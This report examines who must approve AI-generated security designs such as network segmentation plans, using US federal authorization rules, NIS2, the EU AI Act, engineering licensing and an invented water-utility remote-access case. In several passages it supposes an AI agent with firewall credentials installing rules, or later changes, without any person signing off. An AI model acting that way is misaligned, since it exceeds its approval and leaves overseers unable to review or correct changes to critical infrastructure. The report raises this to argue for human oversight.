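# Human sign-off and independent assessment of AI-generated security designs

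## What is being approved, and who approves it

A security-critical design is one whose failure would let an attacker cause serious harm. Examples include network segmentation plans, which divide a network into parts and specify which parts may exchange traffic; access policies, which specify who may do what on which machine; and threat models, which describe what an attacker could target and how, along with the protective measures (controls) the designers chose in response. Until recently, people wrote all of these designs, but language models now draft them too. An organisation that wants to use such a draft must still determine who decides whether it is fit to deploy. That decision is recorded in a sign-off, in which a named person, the signer, states that the design may go into service and takes responsibility for the decision.

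People use "approved" loosely. They may mean that the code built from a design passed its tests, that a colleague read the document and didn't object, or that a director accepted the risk. This ambiguity does limited harm when a human wrote the design, because at least one person has usually thought the whole thing through. With an AI-generated design, it's possible that nobody has, so it matters a great deal which of these things happened.

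### The design and what implements it

A design is a set of decisions that code and configuration carry out. In a network, the decision that outside contractors may reach the pumps only through one monitored machine is part of the design, and the rules an engineer types into a particular firewall are part of the implementation. If the plan itself lists a rule that opens a path, however, that path is a design decision, and an engineer who copies the rule exactly has made no mistake. If the engineer mistypes an address, the error is in the implementation.

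The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how federal agencies manage security risk in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under this framework, the system owner records the design in a separate document, the security plan, before anyone builds the controls. The plan describes how each control should work in that particular system, in enough detail to build it correctly and assess it afterwards. For hardware or software controls, this typically means planned inputs, expected behaviour and expected outputs. A security architect or system security officer decides which part of the system implements each control. A draft that only recommends "strong authentication" would not meet this standard, whether a person or an AI wrote it, because it is too vague to approve.

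*Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction among errors, calling an error in the implementation a bug and an error in the design a flaw. Its list of flaws came from a workshop where software security specialists pooled findings from their own design reviews and from outside data, so it reflects practitioners' experience and doesn't measure how often each flaw occurs. The distinction between bugs and flaws doesn't depend on those frequencies.

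One of their examples shows how a system can have a security flaw even when its code is correct. Suppose a design identifies each user by the network address of the user's computer. A programmer implements the comparison correctly, and every test confirms that only the listed address gets in. But many networks assign the same address to different computers at different times. When the address moves to another computer, whoever uses that computer gets in as the original user. The code does exactly what the design requires, so someone has to change the design to make users prove who they are with something they know, have or are.

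Tests and code review check whether the implementation matches the design. A system can pass both even if its design is wrong, so the design needs separate approval. That approval does not verify the implementation. For example, a signer who approves a segmentation plan does not yet know whether the installed firewall matches it.

### Four acts that pass for one

Four different acts go by the name of approval, and each leaves a different piece of paper behind.

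| Act | What the person decides or finds out | What it produces | Who usually performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | What is wrong with the design and how to improve it | Comments and a revised design | Colleagues of the designer; the engineers who will build or run the system |
| Independent assessment | Whether the design meets stated criteria | A report of findings | Someone who did not produce the design and does not answer to those who did |
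| Acceptance of residual risk | Whether the organisation can live with the risk that remains once the controls are in place | A recorded acceptance of that risk | A senior manager who answers for the operation |
| Sign-off | Whether the design may go into service | A named and dated decision, sometimes with conditions | The signer: a qualified engineer or a manager with the authority to decide |

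The US federal process separates the assessor's work from the manager's. A leaflet for small businesses from the US Department of Defense's chief information officer describes assessment and authorization as separate steps. Assessing means determining whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. Authorizing means deciding that the risk of running the system is acceptable. An assessor may find that every control works on a system that is still too risky to run, and a manager may knowingly keep a system running with a broken control because switching it off would be worse.

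The two tasks also call for different people. According to NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), a table of who does what in the framework, assessors are chosen for their technical expertise and level of independence. A NIST FAQ on the assess step calls for an independent assessor or team for any system the agency has rated as moderate or high impact. Other officials, including the senior information security officer, may advise the authorizing official on whether the risk is acceptable, but the authorizing official makes the decision. NIST's glossary defines the authorizing official as the person with authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk.

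That official reviews a package of documents. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page on the authorize step lists an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. The official sees the design in the security plan and the assessors' findings in the assessment reports. NIST says the purpose of the step is accountability, and its authorization control, reproduced on CSF Tools' *CA-6* page, states that the official accepts the risk and is both responsible and accountable for it.

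A federal authorization therefore does two of the four jobs at once, accepting the residual risk and permitting the system to run. Organisations outside government may have similar roles, as the same text notes, but they are free to split the jobs. They have good reason to do so for a technical design, because an engineer may be the only person able to judge whether a segmentation plan works, while the general manager may be the only person entitled to accept the risk to a town's water supply. The organisation may never have accepted the risk if only the engineer signs, and nobody competent may have checked the design if only the manager does.

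Accepting residual risk is the act most likely to happen by accident, because an organisation that deploys a design takes on its risk whether or not anyone records the decision. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, conclude that no system with a communication link is completely secure and that some residual risk always remains.

Small organisations will struggle to find a different person for each of the four acts. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron and colleagues, 2026) reports that about four in five of the 49,680 community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer. The smaller utilities may have only a few staff with a wide range of duties, so one person might review a design, accept its risk and sign it off. That can be defensible if the person understands the difference between these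 acts and records each one. Independent assessment, however, by definition requires somebody from outside.

### What drops out as AI does more

At the lightest level of use, an engineer asks a language model for one section of a design, such as a list of threats or a table of firewall rules, and works it into their own plan. The engineer no longer writes that section. The loss is limited because they still decide how the section fits the rest of the design, but they can paste in a firewall table without asking why each rule is there, as they would have to if they wrote it by hand.

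When the model produces the whole architecture, no person has chosen between alternatives or worked out how the parts depend on each other. A reviewer normally asks the designer why a connection exists, and the designer remembers or admits to having forgotten. A reviewer can ask a model the same question, but the answer may be newly generated, plausible text with no record of any reasoning behind it. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that the systems it covers frequently generate intermediate claims, such as a suspected vulnerability or a fact about how data flows, that look plausible but may be wrong. An architecture rests on dozens of such claims about equipment, traffic and people, at least some of which a human designer would have had to look up.

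With an agent, a model that can run commands and act over several steps, there can also be no separate decision to deploy. An agent that holds the firewall's credentials can write a rule and install it in one run. Unless somebody has built in a stop, nobody signs off on the rule, the organisation takes on the residual risk without anyone accepting it, and any review happens after the rule is installed. Whoever gave the agent its credentials may feel that this amounted to approval, but it covered only the use of the tool, because the design did not exist yet.

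Adding more models does not fill the gap. The same survey describes the Agentic Multi-LLM Network, in which several network nodes, each with a language model, propose ways to optimise a network. A consensus procedure then selects the reliable proposals and rejects malicious or unreliable ones, and a blockchain keeps an audit trail. The proposals concern network optimisation, so the case is only an analogy for security design. Such a vote may well filter out bad proposals, and the trail may show exactly how the vote went, but neither makes a person answerable for the result. If the models share an error about a piece of equipment, they can also endorse it unanimously.

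### An invented example: remote access for a water utility

In this fictional example, a utility has an office network, a control-room network from which operators watch the plant, and a pump-controller network. The controllers are small industrial computers that start and stop the pumps. Outside vendors maintain them and want to do so remotely. A manager asks an AI system to draft remote maintenance access, and the system returns a complete architecture that adds a fourth network, the vendor gateway. Its central rule is that vendors may reach the controllers only through the gateway. Nobody has installed anything yet.

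The draft resembles a reference architecture that Tang and colleagues describe, in which the remote user's session ends in a buffer zone between two firewalls. A server in that zone checks the user's identity by more than one factor, limits what the user can reach, and opens a separate connection into the control network. The firewalls restrict traffic by network, port and protocol, and the components in the zone log what the user does. NIST built and demonstrated example versions in a laboratory. Adoption is voluntary, and Tang and colleagues tell each utility to tailor its practices to its own needs.

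They also assume that the utility has already weighed the risk and wants two-way remote access. It could instead send alarms out over a one-way link, or keep all work on site. In the invented case, the manager asked for remote access and the model supplied it, so nothing in the draft would prompt a reviewer who reads only that to ask whether the utility should have remote access at all. Whoever accepts the residual risk should make that decision.

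The draft has three flaws.

Flaw (a) is a firewall rule that lets a backup server in the office network connect directly to the pump controllers. Office machines receive email and browse the web, and an attacker who takes over the backup server can reach the pumps without going through the gateway. The firewall rule looks harmless because a utility does want copies of its controllers' programs. But the main purpose of segmentation in industrial networks is to keep a break-in on the office side from spreading to the control side, as Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues explain for the power grid. This one rule defeats that purpose, even though the design still satisfies the central rule about vendors.

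Flaw (b) concerns login. The invented draft requires the controllers to check a digital certificate, a cryptographic credential that is hard to forge, from anyone who connects. The utility's controllers do not support certificates, so login will fail on installation day, and a technician under pressure will probably fall back on a shared password. The problem is common. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report that many older field devices in power grids cannot handle certificates, and Tang and colleagues warn that smaller water utilities may own equipment that works well but lacks security functions. In one of the NIST laboratory builds, the remote access server manages the credentials for the equipment behind it, so the equipment itself has to do less.

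Flaw (c) is that the draft provides no emergency access for when the gateway is down. An outage that would only cause a delay in an office is more serious in a control network, where availability comes first because the physical process keeps running whether or not anyone can log in. Arce and colleagues count recovery systems that fail insecurely among the classic design flaws, and this draft leaves the staff to invent their own recovery system. If a pump faults at night and the vendor cannot get in, someone will restore access by plugging a mobile modem into the controller network, and the modem may well still be connected a year later.

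## Finding the rules that require a human decision

In the invented case, the water utility's manager has a complete draft design for remote maintenance access but has installed none of it. Before choosing someone to check the draft, the manager needs to know whether a law already requires a particular person to approve it. If so, the utility can't choose its signer freely, and putting the design into use without that person's approval breaks the law even if the design is sound.

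Almost no laws specifically address AI-generated designs. Lawmakers have instead attached the relevant duties to the system that goes into service, the organisation that runs it, the AI product, or the profession of the person who does the work. A rule that predates language models can therefore apply in full to a design generated by one. The manager also has to check what the rule requires a person to approve, because it may require someone to accept a risk or adopt a policy without requiring them to examine the design.

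### The authorizing official in US federal agencies

The clearest requirement applies to US federal agencies. Each agency must assign a senior official as the authorizing official for a system, and under the NIST control that CSF Tools reproduces, that official must authorize the system "before commencing operations". The control is also in the low, moderate and high baselines for operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and drive physical equipment such as pumps and valves. A federal pump-control system therefore needs this authorization even if the agency rates it low impact. Federal law and White House policy make NIST's framework binding on agencies, while other organisations may adopt it voluntarily.

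The official accepts risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. According to NIST, no other official in the organisation can accept it. The official also approves the system's plans, including the security plan that contains the design, so the same person approves the design and accepts the risk. That person usually controls the system's budget or runs the operation the system supports.

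NIST allows an authorizing official to delegate everything to a designated representative except the authorization decision and the signing of the document that records it. The US Department of Defense (DoD) reserves slightly more for the official. Its job description *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative*, on DoD Cyber Exchange, labels three tasks "Authorizing Official only": approving the assessment plans, approving the authorization package, and determining whether the risk is acceptable. The representative may still review the plans and manage the package.

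The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) shows how a large organisation can move the decision closer to the field without breaking this rule. The memo appoints corps commanders as the authorizing officials for their own deployed networks. A commander may not delegate authorization decisions or accept risk beyond the firewall that bounds the corps network. The commander's representative must be appointed in writing and trained to the same standard, but may not make risk-based decisions. The memo remains in force until further notice.

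For federal agencies, NIST treats the authorizing official's role as an inherent function of government and reserves it for government personnel. This restriction was presumably meant for contractors, who can't sign however well they know the system, but it also rules out software. An AI system may still draft the security plan, and even the memo recommending approval, because the limits on delegation cover only the decision and the signature.

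The duty is less clear when a design changes a system that already has its authorization. NIST leaves it to the authorizing official to determine whether a change is significant enough to require a new decision. The DoD also has a shorter route, which DoD CIO calls "Assess Only", for products below the level of a whole system. Under it, an assessor examines a router or firewall, and the DoD then adds the device to a system that already has its authorization. That makes sense for a replacement device of the same kind. It would be a poor fit for an AI-generated rule table that opens a new path to the pumps, because the equipment can be identical while the design is different. (Agencies that use continuous authorization handle changes differently again.)

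The duty can also apply to private companies. A commercial system needs an authorization if it connects to the DoD's network or if a DoD component uses it. The vendor cannot start the process without a DoD program manager to sponsor the system. If the authorization is missing, the agency has no permission to run the system, but neither the framework nor the control sets a fine.

### Management bodies under NIS2

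The European Union's main cybersecurity law for essential services places a similar duty higher up the organisation. Article 20 of *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, covers "essential" and "important" entities. Their management bodies, such as a board of directors, must approve the entity's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. National law must also make it possible to hold those bodies liable if the entity breaks the rules on such measures.

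The duty depends on the type of organisation, and it applies whether or not anything new is about to go live. The Directive covers medium-sized and larger organisations in the sectors it lists, including drinking water. It also covers some smaller organisations, such as the sole provider of an essential service in a country and any organisation in a listed sector whose disruption could significantly affect public safety or health.

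Article 21 lists the minimum measures, which include access control policies, supplier security, business continuity, multi-factor authentication where appropriate, and security in acquiring, developing and maintaining systems. All of these are relevant to the water utility's draft, which specifies which outside vendors may connect and how they log in, but not what happens when the gateway fails.

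It is less clear whether the board must approve the draft itself, because Article 20 does not specify how detailed a "measure" is. On a narrow reading, the board approves a policy ("vendors connect only through a monitored gateway") and leaves the architecture to its staff. On a broad reading, opening the control network to outsiders is itself a new measure, so the board must approve the plan for doing it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) cites Recital 137, which calls for a high level of responsibility for these measures and requires the management body to approve them and supervise their use. The training rule also suggests that the board should be involved in the plan. Board members must learn enough to identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them, which prepares them to question a remote-access plan but not to audit it down to the firewall tables.

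The cautious course is for the board to approve remote access and the main features of the architecture, and to leave individual rules to engineers unless they change who can reach the controllers. Article 20 has no clause letting the management body delegate its approval. It also doesn't require anyone technically qualified to sign, so a board could meet the Directive's approval requirement even if the draft it approved still had the path from the backup server to the pumps.

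*NIS2 Personal Liability*, Vaile's briefing for company directors, lists fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and temporary bans on individuals holding management positions. National law must allow fines at least that high. Publicly owned bodies are a partial exception because the Directive preserves each country's rules on the liability of public institutions, civil servants and elected officials. A councillor on a municipal water board may therefore carry less personal risk than a company director who approves the same plan.

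NIS2 was in force in late 2026, but as a directive it applies through national law. The utility has to read its own country's statute, which may be stricter because the Directive sets only a minimum.

### Does the EU AI Act reach a tool that only drafts?

Article 14 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply to an AI-generated security design. Where it does apply, it requires something other than a person's approval of the design, despite its title, "Human oversight".

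*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight. The provider, the company that develops the AI system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills under Article 26(2). In general, neither duty requires a person to sign off each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where in most cases at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent requirement for network designs.

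These rules apply only to high-risk systems, and an AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act and needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is that its intended purpose appears in Annex III. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the infrastructure uses listed there cover AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

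A tool that drafts a water utility's network plan falls outside that list because it is not a "safety component" as the European Commission interprets the term in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the Commission separates safety components from cybersecurity components and excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category. The Commission also excludes systems that merely support, inform or optimise without performing a direct protective function. Both exclusions apply to the drafting tool, because it designs cybersecurity measures and does not itself protect the water system during operation.

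According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission's position is that only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so human involvement does not keep it out of that class. For example, if a company sold an AI system that adjusted a pump's overpressure shutdown, the system would still be high-risk even if an operator had to press "accept" each time.

Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* also quotes an exception in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A complete architecture with its firewall rules filled in could easily influence a decision, because the person deciding may have no other design to compare it with. This would weaken a company's argument, if it made one, that the draft is only preparation for a human decision. The drafting tool is not a listed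 system because of its purpose, and if that purpose changed, this exception would be unlikely to exempt it.

Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) seems to contradict this reading of the guidelines, reporting that the Commission identifies AI used for cybersecurity as potentially within scope. That statement concerns the product route, where the assessment focuses on how much control or influence the AI has over a hazardous process and whether its failure could create or increase a risk. A manufacturer that builds AI-based intrusion blocking into a machine would need to examine this route closely. The route is unlikely to matter in the invented case, because a manager who asks a general-purpose model for a network plan isn't putting a safety component into a product.

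These conclusions rest on draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comment until 23 July. In the part on general principles, the European Commission (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts the original deadlines for high-risk systems at August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed these deadlines, to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 therefore did not yet apply in late 2026. Once it applies, breaches of the high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that the rules will apply to systems already in service only if their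 design changes significantly after the new dates, and that the position of public authorities is unclear. Anyone checking the wording now needs the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the changes marked.

Article 14 is still useful because it addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of this bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe the provision is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

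They doubt that the provision will achieve much. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, partly because of organisational and personal factors that the provider doesn't control. The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a machine, a regulator would have to show what an unbiased reviewer should have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. They propose that the technical standards that implement the Act refer to current research on the bias.

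Enforcement is harder for some decisions in a security design than for others. An investigator could show that a reviewer who accepted flaw (b) had failed to check whether the utility's controllers support certificates, because that is a matter of fact. The difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe is greatest for judgements about acceptable risk, such as whether the utility should have allowed remote access at all.

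### When a design needs an engineer's seal

Engineering licensing makes a named person answer for a design. In the United States, each state has its own licensing law, and several conditions usually have to hold before that law applies to a security design. The work must count as the practice of engineering, which state laws tend to define as work that requires engineering training and affects public health, safety or property. The work must not be exempt, and many states exempt engineers working in-house for certain employers. The document must be of a kind that needs a seal, such as plans submitted to a public authority.

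A remote-access design can meet these conditions when it is part of a larger project. If the utility builds a new pumping station, the state's drinking-water regulator will typically require sealed plans, which may include the control system and its connections. The engineer who seals them must have had responsible charge of the work, meaning direct control over it while it was in progress. An engineer who receives a finished architecture from a language model and stamps it has not met this requirement, even if the architecture is good.

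The same design usually needs no seal when the utility's own IT staff add it to an existing plant. People tend to treat it as a network change, and most people who design secure networks have a computing background and no engineering licence. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the US licensing exams, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019 because so few candidates took it. The seal is missing because of that history, even though an open network path to the pumps can do as much damage as an undersized pipe.

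Where a seal is required, the state board can fine an engineer who misuses it or revoke their licence, and practising without a licence is an offence in many states. Requirements differ in other countries, so a utility in the EU has to check its national law.

### What the security agencies advise

The most directly relevant official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Nine agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published it in December 2025, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies state that the document is entirely voluntary and imposes no requirements.

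Their strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They consider the models too unreliable, since a model can fabricate a plausible but false answer that someone then has to act on. They use "safety" only for physical safety and treat security separately, so the warning does not strictly cover a network plan. In a waterworks, however, a security decision can also affect physical safety. If a firewall rule lets an intruder run the pumps, people may end up without safe water.

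The guidance mainly concerns AI built into OT, such as a model that predicts when a generator will fail, but its advice on "more passive" systems also applies well to a model that a manager consults at a desk. The agencies advise operators and engineers to put the AI's recommendations through the organisation's existing change management process, in which staff propose, check and approve alterations to a plant. At the utility, the draft would enter the same queue as a vendor's proposal, and the same people could refuse it. The agencies are warier of AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting such control without a human in the loop and adding points at which a person must intervene.

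The agencies also recommend that any AI system the utility connects fit its existing rules on devices, including the need to get approval for new connection paths such as remote access. They advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially ones that outsiders host. Network diagrams and equipment inventories stay useful to attackers for years. In the invented case, a manager who pasted both into a public chatbot to get a better draft may have created a security problem before anyone reviewed the design.

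The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and recommend clear roles for everyone involved, but they don't specify who should sign. A utility could follow all of the document's advice without a named person having approved the design for service.

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers it | Penalty | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal authorization | Authorizing official, a government employee in federal agencies | A federal system is about to start operating, or changes significantly | No permission to operate | In force |
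| NIS2, Article 20 | Management body | The organisation is an essential or important entity | Essential entities: maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover; possible management bans | In force through national law |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk AI system; the deployer assigns the overseers | The AI system's intended purpose is high-risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
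| US state engineering law | Licensed engineer | The work counts as engineering, no exemption applies and the document needs a seal | Fine; loss of licence | In force, varies by state |
| CISA and partners' principles | Nobody in particular | The operator chooses to follow them | None | Voluntary guidance |

### The water utility in the EU and in the US

Suppose first that the utility is in an EU country and has 80 employees. NIS2 applies because the utility supplies drinking water and is at least medium-sized. If it is no larger than medium-sized, it normally counts as an "important" entity rather than an "essential" one, and the maximum fine that national law must allow drops to €7 million or 1.4% of turnover. The management body must approve the cybersecurity measures, so the manager should give it the remote-access plan and the alternatives the draft left out, such as one-way alarms or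 on-site work only. The management body can't meet this duty by noting that an AI system produced the plan or that a vendor recommended it.

No other EU rule in the table adds a signature requirement. The drafting tool falls outside the infrastructure category in the Commission's draft guidelines, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply. National engineering law may require a seal if the design is part of a construction project. If the utility had only 12 employees, even the board's duty would depend on whether a failure could significantly affect public health. The manager should ask the national authority about this rather than assume that a small utility is exempt.

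The same utility in a US town of 20,000 people would not be a federal agency, so it would have no authorizing official unless it chose to create one. Federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. This certification is not an approval of any design. The threshold excludes roughly four in five community water systems, based on figures from Tang and colleagues. State law could add a cybersecurity rule or require a seal, and a contract or insurance policy could require approval. If none of these requirements applies, the manager can implement the draft without anyone's signature.

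If the US Army ran the same pumps on one of its own bases, the system could not lawfully start until an authorizing official had accepted the risk, even though the hazard to the people drinking the water would be the same. Some civilian utilities also need a person's approval. Mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid require a named senior manager to approve the cybersecurity policies for the more critical systems at least every 15 months. Federal law has no equivalent for civilian water utilities.

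In both versions of the case, an AI agent with access to the firewall could add a rule like flaw (a) after the original approval, without review by the board or a senior official. Under NIS2, the board would have approved the measures but not that rule, and Article 20 does not clearly require the rule to go back to the board. Even in a federal agency, the authorizing official can decide whether a change is significant only if someone reports it. In the US town, no general federal rule would require anyone to approve the agent's change.

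## Choosing who signs and what the signature means

A board subject to NIS2 or a federal authorizing official can approve a design while relying on other people's technical judgement. The invented utility in the US town may have no legally required signer. In each case, the organisation must still choose the person whose judgement everyone else will rely on.

The most developed rules for choosing who signs come from engineering, where licensed engineers have long sealed work that other people drafted. *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, a policy page of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), reports exemptions from licensing in 53 US states and territories. A utility that the rules don't bind can still follow them, and engineering bodies have already worked out how they apply to AI.

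### One engineer and two AI drafts

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code of ethics to described situations. Case 24-2, published as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience. A client hires Engineer A to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site that A has observed for over a year. The mentor who used to check A's reports has retired. Engineer A has AI software draft both the report and the plans. The software is new to the market, and A has never used it before.

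A checks the report closely, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for its phrasing to detect copied text. A gives the plans only a cursory review and adjusts some elements to suit the site. A then seals the work and doesn't mention the AI. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require, so the client sends them back.

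The board reached three conclusions:

1. A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. A was competent and verified the text thoroughly. But A had entered the client's information into an open-source AI interface without permission, which the board considered tantamount to making it public, and had left out citations to technical authorities.
2. Using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself. A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans.
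3. A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI, unless their contract required it. The board still advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The third conclusion is less settled than it looks, because earlier in the same opinion the board wrote that the AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code's duty to give credit for engineering work. Credit is an odd reason, since a language model has no reputation to protect. A better reason to disclose AI use in a security design is to warn readers that there may be no designer to ask about a rule.

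The NSPE opinion interprets a professional code, but only state boards can grant or revoke licences. The opinion's second conclusion matters most for choosing a signer, because Engineer A was qualified and had the power to reject the plans, yet sealed them even though they lacked safety features.

### Responsible charge starts before the draft

NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to be actively engaged in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing completed documents without having been involved in developing the design does not meet this requirement.

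This definition is hard to reconcile with the board's view of the report. A checked most of the report's text after the AI had written it, yet the board held that the text stayed under A's direction and control, and compared A's review to checking an intern's draft. A had also gathered the source material and refined the prompts. But A had supplied the material for the plans too. The clearest difference is that A tested the claims in the report but barely tested the plans.

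So an engineer can apparently start from a generated draft if they set the task and work through the result until the design decisions are their own. According to the board, the engineer outlines guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges the program's recommendations, makes sure they understand the output, and accepts it only if it meets their own and the profession's standards.

At the water utility, no engineer has done any of this. To fix this, an engineer first writes down which machines need to reach the pump controllers, what the staff will do if the link fails, and whether one-way alarms would be enough. The engineer then opens the draft and treats it as one proposal among several. An engineer who has already listed the machines that need access will notice the backup server in flaw (a). Without that list, the rule may seem reasonable.

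Some licensing rules describe this involvement as acts that an outsider could verify. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists setting the method of work, setting quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs, correcting errors and changing documents. If a signer made no changes to a long AI-generated design, the design may have been good, but the utility should still ask what the signer did to check it.

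The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) applies responsible charge to AI in more detail in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The board adopted the guidelines for its licensees on 16 July 2025. Under them, an engineer must exercise direct control over the work and oversee all the data that goes into the AI. The engineer should be able to answer questions about the decisions and to change or reject the work both during the process and at the end. They should also keep records of inputs, outputs, calculations, drawings, tool assessments and validation methods.

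The strictest requirement is that the engineer be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an engineer can't be expected to match its wording. The requirement makes more sense as a test of understanding, meaning that the engineer could produce an equivalent design from the same facts and defend it. A competent engineer could do that for the utility's gateway and a few dozen firewall rules. For an access policy with thousands of rules it might take months, which would remove much of the reason for using AI, but the guidelines make no exception for size. They also advise engineers not to use AI on projects for which they lack established competence.

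### Picking the signer at the utility

Whoever signs at the utility has to understand both networks and pump control. An office IT administrator might notice the backup server's path to the pumps but not know that the controllers can't handle certificates, while a pump technician might know about the certificates but miss the path. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, two people can each sign for a stated part, but one of them must also sign for the whole. On one US construction project, the engineer of record took responsibility only up to the tops of the footings and piers, and the precast concrete engineer only for the components. No licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the overall structure until a review exposed the gap.

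The signer also needs the authority to keep the design out of service by refusing to sign. A general manager who can overrule the signer should have to do so in writing and under their own name. The manager who requested the draft is a poor choice of signer because they want the project to go ahead and may lack the technical knowledge to judge the design. If the signer is an engineer who reports to that manager, they need a way to raise objections with someone more senior.

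The signer can't judge the design without access to the evidence, including the prompts and documents given to the AI system, the equipment inventory, the controllers themselves and the operators who work at night. If a vendor refuses to explain how its gateway handles logins, the signer should either refuse the design or state that the approval does not cover the gateway's login functions. Refusing is safer here because the whole architecture depends on that gateway.

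A utility with no suitable engineer on staff can hire one from outside, ideally before anyone prompts an AI system. It should check whether its state lets that engineer take responsible charge of work by people the engineer doesn't employ. North Carolina did not allow this until its board widened the rule in May 2024, as the board's lawyer explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024). The outside engineer's signature is not also an independent assessment, because a properly involved signer has helped produce the design.

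### What a signature certifies

Each change to Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor wrote the change or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the line because only a human can legally certify that statement. The human who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, check that it complies with the licence, add their own line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

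With this line, the contributor states where the code came from and takes responsibility for it. The contributor doesn't need any qualification, and the project's maintainers decide whether the code goes into the kernel, so the line isn't the kind of sign-off a utility needs, despite its name.

| Signature | What the signer certifies or takes on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal, as NSPE and North Carolina describe it | Competence in the subject and control over the work throughout | Whether the organisation accepts the residual risk |
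| Linux "Signed-off-by" line on AI-assisted code | The right to submit the code; the submitter must also review it and take full responsibility | The submitter's qualifications; whether maintainers accept the change |
| Sign-off on a security-critical design | Competence, control, and a decision that this version may go into service | Whether the installed system matches; anything that changes later |

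If a utility copied only the Linux rule, every design would have a human name on it, but that person might not be able to tell whether the design worked. Under the engineering rule alone, a design could be signed by someone competent with no record that an AI system was involved. The sign-off should therefore state both how much control the signer had over the work and where the draft came from.

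### Who answers if the design fails

A signature makes the signer answerable for their own judgement, but the employer, the AI vendor and the integrator (the company that installs and connects the equipment) keep their own responsibilities. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering companies, interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, AI consultancies, insurance, law and licensing. They consistently held that responsibility stays with the engineering firm and its licensed engineers, however much AI the firm uses. The institute chose the participants deliberately and doesn't claim to measure opinion across the profession. The technology vendors also have an obvious interest in responsibility staying with engineering firms.

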